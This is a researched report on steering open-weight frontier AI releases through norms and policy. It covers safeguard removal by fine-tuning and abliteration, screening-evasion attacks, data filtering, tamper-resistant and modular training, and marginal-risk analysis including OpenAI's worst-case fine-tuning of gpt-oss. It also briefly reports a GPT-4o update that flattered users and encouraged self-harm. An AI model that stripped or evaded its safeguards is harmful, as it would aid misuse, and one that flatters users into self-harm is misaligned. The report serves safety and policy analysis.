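# Steering open-weight frontier AI models through release norms and policy: the arguments and the evidence

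## Open-weight models and the ways their release can be influenced

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Models have billions of them, and the largest have trillions. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or change the model without asking its developer. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests to those servers.

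In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In the same month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched new flagship models but did not publish the weights. Steering means deliberately influencing which capable models are released with open weights, when, in what form, and by whom. People disagree about whether anyone should attempt this and whether it is possible.

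### Training, fine-tuning and distillation

A developer makes a language model by training it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions, writes working code and declines certain requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, by putting its July model, Kimi K3, through a large further round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of fields, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The weights of K3 were already public, so in principle another company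 with similar computing power could have tried the same thing. An open-weight model may therefore become more capable after its release, as other people train it further.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. It needs much less data and computing than the original training, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*, but it can still take a lot of memory. Full fine-tuning of Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes, about four times as much as loading the model at its original precision. Less demanding methods train a small set of additional weights and leave the original ones unchanged, though the resulting model sometimes performs worse. People fine-tune open-weight models on a very large scale, with more than 170,000 derivative models built on Alibaba's Qwen family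 alone, according to an account of Hugging Face's autumn survey in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

The technique that adapts a model to a rare language can also remove its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping people cause harm. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others are part of the service that runs the model, such as a filter that blocks requests before they reach it, and people who download the weights don't get these.

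Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it to make small versions of its reasoning model R1, and Solaiman and colleagues note that one with 8 billion parameters (weights) can run on a personal computer. Since distillation needs only outputs, a closed model can be distilled too, which may pass on some of its ability without releasing its weights.

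### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call all of these models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that most such releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline. It cites two attempts to define the terms. The Open Source AI Definition, from the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, the Open Source Initiative, requires code, weights and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades a release by which components the developer has published and under which licences. The Open Source Initiative's definition works more like a pass-or-fail test,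 although the paper describes both as treating openness as a spectrum.

Nearly all developers fail to meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe the definition requires. Some developers release more. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code, as Tech.eu reported in *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The American institute Ai2 released its Olmicro models with training checkpoints, code and logs, according to the *Open source* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion.

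The missing data matter a great deal to researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less to people who want to run or alter it, because the weights are enough for that. Disputes about release therefore focus on the weights.

Open weights can also come with licence conditions. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which requires a company that sells the model as a service and earns over $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". These limits do not apply to use inside a company. The terms protect Moonshot's business, and they work on firms that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but nothing in the weights file enforces them.

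### Who controls what, from internal use to public download

Solaiman and colleagues describe a gradient of release, with many positions between a model that nobody outside the company can access and one that anybody can copy. These are the main positions at the end of 2026.

| Form of access | Example | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Any model before launch | The developer | Anything, including deleting it |
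| Vetted customers | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The developer or a licensed host | Choose the customers, monitor use, end access |
| Public hosted access | GPT-6.2 Astra | The developer or a licensed host | Filter requests, block accounts, alter or retire the model |
| Download under a company licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware | Go to court over the licence, publish a newer version |
| Download with data and training code | The Swiss national model | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a newer version |

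Customers usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The host can identify users, limit how much they send, monitor them and cut them off. Customers give up some privacy as a result, and the host may change the model without notice. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service.

One set of weights can occupy two of these positions at once. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Once anyone can download the weights, a developer can no longer apply different safeguards to different users. Tse and colleagues stress that a company can release a closed model's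 weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are released.

Most people lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model, even though they can download it. IT之家 calculates that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes and cost about $32,000 in early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Ten of them, costing about $320,000, would barely hold the compressed file, without the extra memory the model needs while it runs. Renting chips has a lower upfront cost, and many users leave the hosting to another company. Amazon's cloud division, for example, offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot on its Bedrock service, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The cloud company can monitor those customers'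 use of the models and block it, a control the developer gave up by releasing the weights. This safeguard works only while models are too big for most people to run, and only for users who have no reason to avoid monitoring.

### Who publishes weights at the end of 2026

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Most of the open-weight models that come close are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The phone maker Xiaomi also publishes weights. The leading European developer is Mistral, in France. In the United States, OpenAI has its gpt-oss models and Meta has Muse Glimmer. The newest large entrant is Amazon, which released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

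How close open-weight models come to closed ones depends on the measure. In a comparison Amazon (2026) published alongside Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 75.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, but only 35.7 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, against Fable's 70.2. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results, but they generally don't favor open models, including Ergo. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. The gap is usually summarized as a lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Hugging Face puts this lag at two to five months.

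Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. OpenAI and Google publish some weights but not those of their best models, and TecAdmin lists the flagships of all three among November's closed releases. Alibaba makes the most widely adapted open-weight family, but its new top model, Qwen4-Max, is on the same list. Companies therefore can't be sorted into open and closed, because they decide model by model whether to release weights.

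### What steering can change

Alibaba's choice concerns whether a model's weights are released at all, which is the most basic decision open to influence. The timing of a release can also be influenced. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This twelve-day gap resembles a staged release, in which a developer gives access in steps and makes a check at each one. But Moonshot had announced the deadline for the weights at launch, as The Tribune reported in *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A developer that has already promised a date has less room to act on anything it finds in the meantime.

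Steering can also affect which capabilities a released model has. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use. Moonshot says the released model solves 81% of the problems in an in-house cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, so the intervention had a modest effect.

Who releases open-weight models may also matter. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said that the market lacked an open-weight model from an American company of Amazon's reputation, "so we decided to plug that hole", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Releasing Amazon's model, Ergo, does not make Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen less available, so it will matter only if businesses choose Ergo over them.

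Promotion makes a preferred model more available or more attractive. Funding can do this without forbidding anything, as the Swiss consortium's public supercomputers did. Restriction blocks a model or some uses of it. Anews reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November that the United States restrict new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security systems and other sensitive settings unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. Under such a restriction, Moonshot could still publish its models, and a hospital in Brazil or a criminal anywhere could still download them.

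Either approach can rest on a release norm, a shared expectation that developers follow without legal compulsion, or on a release rule, a binding requirement in law or regulation. A single company's policy becomes a norm only when developers expect it of one another. Most practice so far is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and find that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

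An argument for steering has to show separately both that there is a harm worth preventing and that a norm or policy would change the outcome. The harm should be measured by marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already create. If one lab withholds a model and users turn to a comparable one from another lab, which is called substitution, the first lab has given something up and the outcome is much the same.

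Moonshot limited its own model's cybersecurity skill, holding it to 81% on an in-house test. In the results that Moonshot published with K3.1 Pro, which IT之家 reproduces, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 85.7% on the same test. This is only one test, and Moonshot designed it, but if the result holds up elsewhere, part of the skill that Moonshot left out was already available from a competitor.

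## What a developer gives up when weights are published

The main argument for keeping weights private is that a company hosting its own model can respond to faults and misuse after launch. Testing before release doesn't find every fault, and some users will look for ways to misuse the model. A company that has published the weights mostly can't respond to either problem, and it can't take the weights back, so it has to judge the risks correctly before release. The technical reply is that a developer can build protection into the weights themselves, though how well this works depends on the method and the kind of danger.

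### The controls that end on publication

A developer can publish its service's filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that such filters still guard against accidents and unsophisticated users, and that other companies can build them into products.

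Once the weights are published, the developer also can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines. According to Casper and colleagues, even researchers who study open-weight models struggle to establish how far one has spread and what people use it for. Without this information, it is harder for the developer to learn from one release whether the next will be safe.

Hosted controls are far from perfect. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. But those attempts pass through the host's servers, where the host may notice them, fix the weakness and close the account. An attacker who has downloaded the model can make thousands of attempts without the developer seeing them.

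Some hosts also let customers fine-tune closed models, which creates part of the same problem. A comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, listed four OpenAI models that customers could fine-tune, three of them versions of GPT-4.1. Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only for an older, smaller model. Hosts can screen the training examples that customers upload, but *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well safeguards survive modification, includes attacks that disguise harmful examples to get past the screening. The customised model normally stays on the host's servers, so the host can still shut it down.

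### Why a developer can't reverse the decision

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If testers had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but would have had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

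The UK AI Security Institute suggests that taking a model off download sites still slows its spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. Both measures work best on people who do not particularly want the dangerous version, because anyone who does can keep their copy.

Casper and colleagues note that, after release, a little further training or repeated rounds of reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what the developer advertised. The developer's tests may therefore underestimate what people can do with the same weights a year later.

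Irreversibility matters less when the danger fades with time. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to criminals once defenders have used a better model to find and fix the same flaws. Working instructions for making a pathogen would probably stay dangerous for much longer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same points in a July 2026 statement and wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that testing should settle whether open models are riskier.

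### Safeguards that people have removed

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can stop a model from refusing requests, according to *TamperBench*, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards.

Many people have removed safeguards on purpose. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, reported in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that a search of Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 models that users had explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a figure of over 6,000 for a single removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified more than 11,000 by tracing how models and datasets derive from one another. That method can presumably catch models whose names don't advertise what they are. Hundreds of versions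 of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

These numbers are small compared with the number of Qwen derivatives alone. They also don't show how many people use the modified models, or for what. But the number of modified models matters less than whether any of them is capable, because everyone who wants a model without safeguards can use the same one.

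Users don't necessarily need their own hardware either. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a start-up that hosts open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with their safeguards removed. The company says it aims to let defenders reproduce attacks, and some security firms find such models valuable for this. It offers customers a moderation layer but had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was published. Large cloud companies can monitor how customers use models, but users can easily avoid this if other hosts choose not to do the same.

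*Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on these models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (April 2026) relays findings from a government-funded research centre that extremists are also increasingly turning to models without guardrails. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the models made any attack possible.

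The evidence of actual harm is much stronger for images. Casper cites an observation by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child sexual abuse imagery online, that offenders favour open-source models for generating such images. Offenders can run these models offline on their own devices, where others have little opportunity to moderate or detect what they make. Casper and colleagues state that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic abuse imagery. The loss of monitoring clearly matters here, because offenders choose these models partly to avoid being monitored.

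This evidence doesn't apply directly to frontier language models. Image generators can run on a personal device, while the largest language models are too big for most people to run. Producing an abusive image is also a crime in itself, whereas someone who gets advice on a biological attack still has to carry it out. The images do show that people with a strong motive will find and modify open-weight models, and that developers can't stop them afterwards.

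### Filtering the training data

If developers can't control a model after release, they can try to publish one that lacks dangerous knowledge. Filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training text so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and only trains the model not to reveal it, so an attacker can bring it out with a small amount of fine-tuning. With a filtered model, the attacker has to train the model on the subject itself.

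*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using a series of filters to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

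To test whether the protection would last, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats. These attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and used up to 300 million tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text). The models substantially resisted the attacks, and filtering did more than ten times better than existing defences added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

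An attacker would have to collect three hundred million tokens, roughly as much text as two thousand books. Computing is much less of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder attackers.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer. This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. A host could block such requests, but nobody can block them on a model running on someone else's computer. A model that lacks knowledge of biology may be worse at finding the right documents, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this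 in large models.

Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering was ineffective when Wallace and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on details of the method. Outsiders can't easily check those details. EleutherAI notes that some developers report filtering for safety, but none describe their methods, how much they remove or precisely what effect it has. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, which a commercial developer might not accept.

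In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test of filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences rather than text. The institute found filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Durability was filtering's main advantage in the language models, so the earlier result may not apply to the specialised biological tools that scientists use.

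### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later harmful fine-tuning fail. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack makes less progress, and repeats this many times. In a related technique, unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to perform badly on a dangerous subject while preserving its other abilities.

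These methods have a poor record. Researchers who propose them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Standard safety training and unlearning fail within dozens. The defences probably fail partly because each method trains the model against a narrow class of simulated attacks, and an outside attacker can choose a different kind. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

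Researchers were still working on tamper resistance in 2026. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to strengthen it by scaling up the simulated attacks used in training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode when an attacker continues training. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that it is far too early to dismiss such techniques. That is a reasonable argument for more research, but a defence that lasts a few hundred training steps may delay an attacker by only minutes. The Future of Life Institute lists gpt-oss as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

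### Modular training

A developer that filters training data must choose which users lose a capability. Text about viruses may help someone make a weapon, but vaccine researchers need it too. The developer could train one model on this text for vetted customers and another without it for the public, but each additional version requires another expensive training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get several versions of a model from a single training run. The method, GRAM, stores specialised knowledge in separate parts of the model that the developer can later delete.

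A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which contains a large block of weights. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds several small blocks, or modules, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is the sum of the blocks that are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer, $E_i$ is the $i$-th block, and $m_i$ is 1 when that block is on and 0 when it is off. The core, $E_1$, is always on.

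The developer labels the training text by subject. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both process the text. The module always learns from it, but the core learns only part of the time (half in the main experiment), so that specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and the training program occasionally also switches on a random module, which teaches the core to work with or without the modules. Afterwards the developer can delete the virology module, which should remove most of the specialised knowledge.

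Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. A model scores 0.6 on a subject if it predicts text about that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In one experiment, they treated four topics in a collection of children's stories as if they were sensitive capabilities, then tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
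|---|---|---|---|
| Modular training | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Modular training did almost exactly as well as filtering, while the unlearned model recovered nearly everything that had been removed. The scores for removed topics are far from zero because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story.

The more realistic main experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised or private code. Modular training again closely matched filtering in both what the model kept and what it lost.

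The modular model did better than filtering when some of the labels were missing, as they would be in any collection of trillions of tokens. With only half the data labelled, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and the modular model scored 0.60 (lower is better). The filtered models had trained on unlabelled virology text as ordinary text. The researchers think that in the modular model, a module that had already specialised in virology absorbed much of this text, but they haven't confirmed this.

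Roland and colleagues also trained models of different sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal became more complete as the models grew, both with filtering and with GRAM. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 500 times larger than the largest model they tested.

The results on resistance to fine-tuning call for more caution. The attack in the realistic experiments used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say that this models a limited adversary and that a larger attack should recover part of the capability. Modular training may prove as durable as filtering, but these experiments don't establish that it is.

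For open releases, the researchers suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for trusted customers. For five versions of a model, training with GRAM cost a fifth as much as filtering. A developer that wanted only one complete model and one public model would save one training run out of two, which is still a lot of money at the frontier.

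Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but Roland and colleagues describe it as preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They don't know whether the separation survives post-training, where developers now make many of their gains. They also measured how well the models predict text, which may not fully reflect what the models can do. Deleting a module only removes knowledge, so the public model could presumably still use a dangerous document that someone gave it, as the filtered models could.

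### Cyber skill and other poor fits for filtering

Filtering and modular training both require a developer to separate dangerous material from useful material, which is easier for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. They also conclude that it doesn't durably prevent simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language, and that it doesn't effectively remove some niche scientific topics. Such tendencies probably require little new knowledge, so an attacker can restore them with few examples.

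Cyber skill is also hard to filter out, because the knowledge that lets a programmer find and repair a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, and much of that knowledge comes from ordinary code. A developer could remove attack manuals from the training data and still have a model that is good at attacks because it is good at programming. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

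Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model's score on the company's own cyber test fell only modestly, which is consistent with this concern. Moonshot hasn't shown how thorough the removal was, so a stricter filter might have lowered the score further.

The modular experiments also leave the question open, although cybersecurity was one of their four subjects. Roland and colleagues built that module from research papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, and left ordinary code in the core. The model got worse at predicting such papers, but they didn't test whether it got worse at breaking into computers. They acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

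### The measures the UK institute trusts most

The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 guide covers a wider range of measures, including some that developers can take around a release rather than build into the weights. Its main assessments, which are the best guesses of the institute's technical staff, are as follows.

| Measure | What the developer does | The institute's view |
|---|---|---|
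| Training data curation | Removes harmful material before training | Among the two most important measures, but difficult at web scale |
| Full-access audit | Lets testers modify the weights as an attacker would | Among the two most important measures |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model to resist harmful changes | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes |
| Filters shipped with the model | Publishes external safeguards with the weights | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents |
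| Model tracing | Marks the weights or identifies related models | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful for investigation |
| Staged release | Widens access gradually and monitors each stage | Gives the developer a chance to learn before full release |
| Withholding the weights | Keeps a high-risk model closed | A strong defence against many later risks |

The institute ranks data curation highest for reducing the risk of a release and audits highest for measuring that risk, but says no current measure guarantees safety. Its confidence in data curation isn't entirely independent, since it helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* study, as did Casper and O'Brien. The guide also came out more than a year before the institute's own less favourable result on protein models. Roland and colleagues provide separate evidence for filtering, but only in small models and against weak attacks.

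The case for audits is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any particular safeguard working. Testers who only send requests to the original model learn how it behaves with its safeguards intact, but may learn little about the versions others will make from it. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models describe no tests of modified versions. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. An audit can reduce risk only if the developer completes it before publication and is willing to withhold a model that fails.

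## How much risk one more release adds

From an audit, a developer learns what an attacker could do with a model. That alone doesn't settle whether to publish it, because people can already do some of the same things with a search engine, a closed model or another company's weights. The question is then one of marginal risk, the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't:

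$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. The risk a release adds is the expected harm if the model is released minus the expected harm if it isn't, which is called the baseline. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the developer has to estimate, and much of the argument is over the baseline.

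### Choosing the baseline

The risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that a thousand people attempt some attack. Four would succeed using a search engine, six using existing open-weight models, and seven using the new model. The release adds three successful attacks compared with search, but only one compared with existing open models. Closed models are harder to use as a baseline because their safeguards may fail. Say nine people would succeed with the best closed model if it answered everything, but the host's filters and bans cut that to five. The release then adds two successful attacks compared with the hosted model, or none if attackers can reliably get around those safeguards.

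Under the strict definition, the baseline is the world without the release, where attackers use whatever works best for them. That baseline also changes over time. If another lab would publish an equally capable model three months later, withholding this one prevents only about three months of extra harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) presented the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete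 in six. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

The same steps can lead to opposite conclusions for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and good defences were hard to find. They made the judgement on software flaws in early 2024, assuming that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

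The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. In practice, comparing marginal risks also requires a shared baseline, which people often struggle to establish, according to the *International AI Safety Report* as cited in Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two labs can both truthfully report a small marginal risk while measuring from different baselines.

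### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Starting from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, they played an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

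They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while answering public and in-house question sets. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

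The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it (tricking it past its safeguards).

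| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
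| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated network attacks, without hints | Both scored zero | No comparison |

In favor of release, OpenAI argued from these results that the fine-tuned model probably fell below the High level, as o3 did, because it did no better than o3 overall. OpenAI also pointed out that on most of the biology tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. They say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

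The comparison with other open models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model. DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 would probably have done better after the same treatment. An independent measure also supports the researchers' conclusion. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, where gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, though, and the index measures general ability rather than danger.

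The argument from o3 is weaker. OpenAI had already treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 represented a level of capability OpenAI considered acceptable, not the most a model could do at the time. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that larger training sets and better tools might have given an attacker a more capable model. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with it on the outside tests.

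### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model that only matches what closed models could do a few months earlier makes existing capabilities, rather than new ones, available without a host's controls. The lag between the closed and open models is how long those controls last, and so how long defenders have to prepare.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the index and found the last date on which the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. Their test was lenient. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations from resampled benchmark results. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores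 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also sometimes hold back their best models, which outsiders then can't score.

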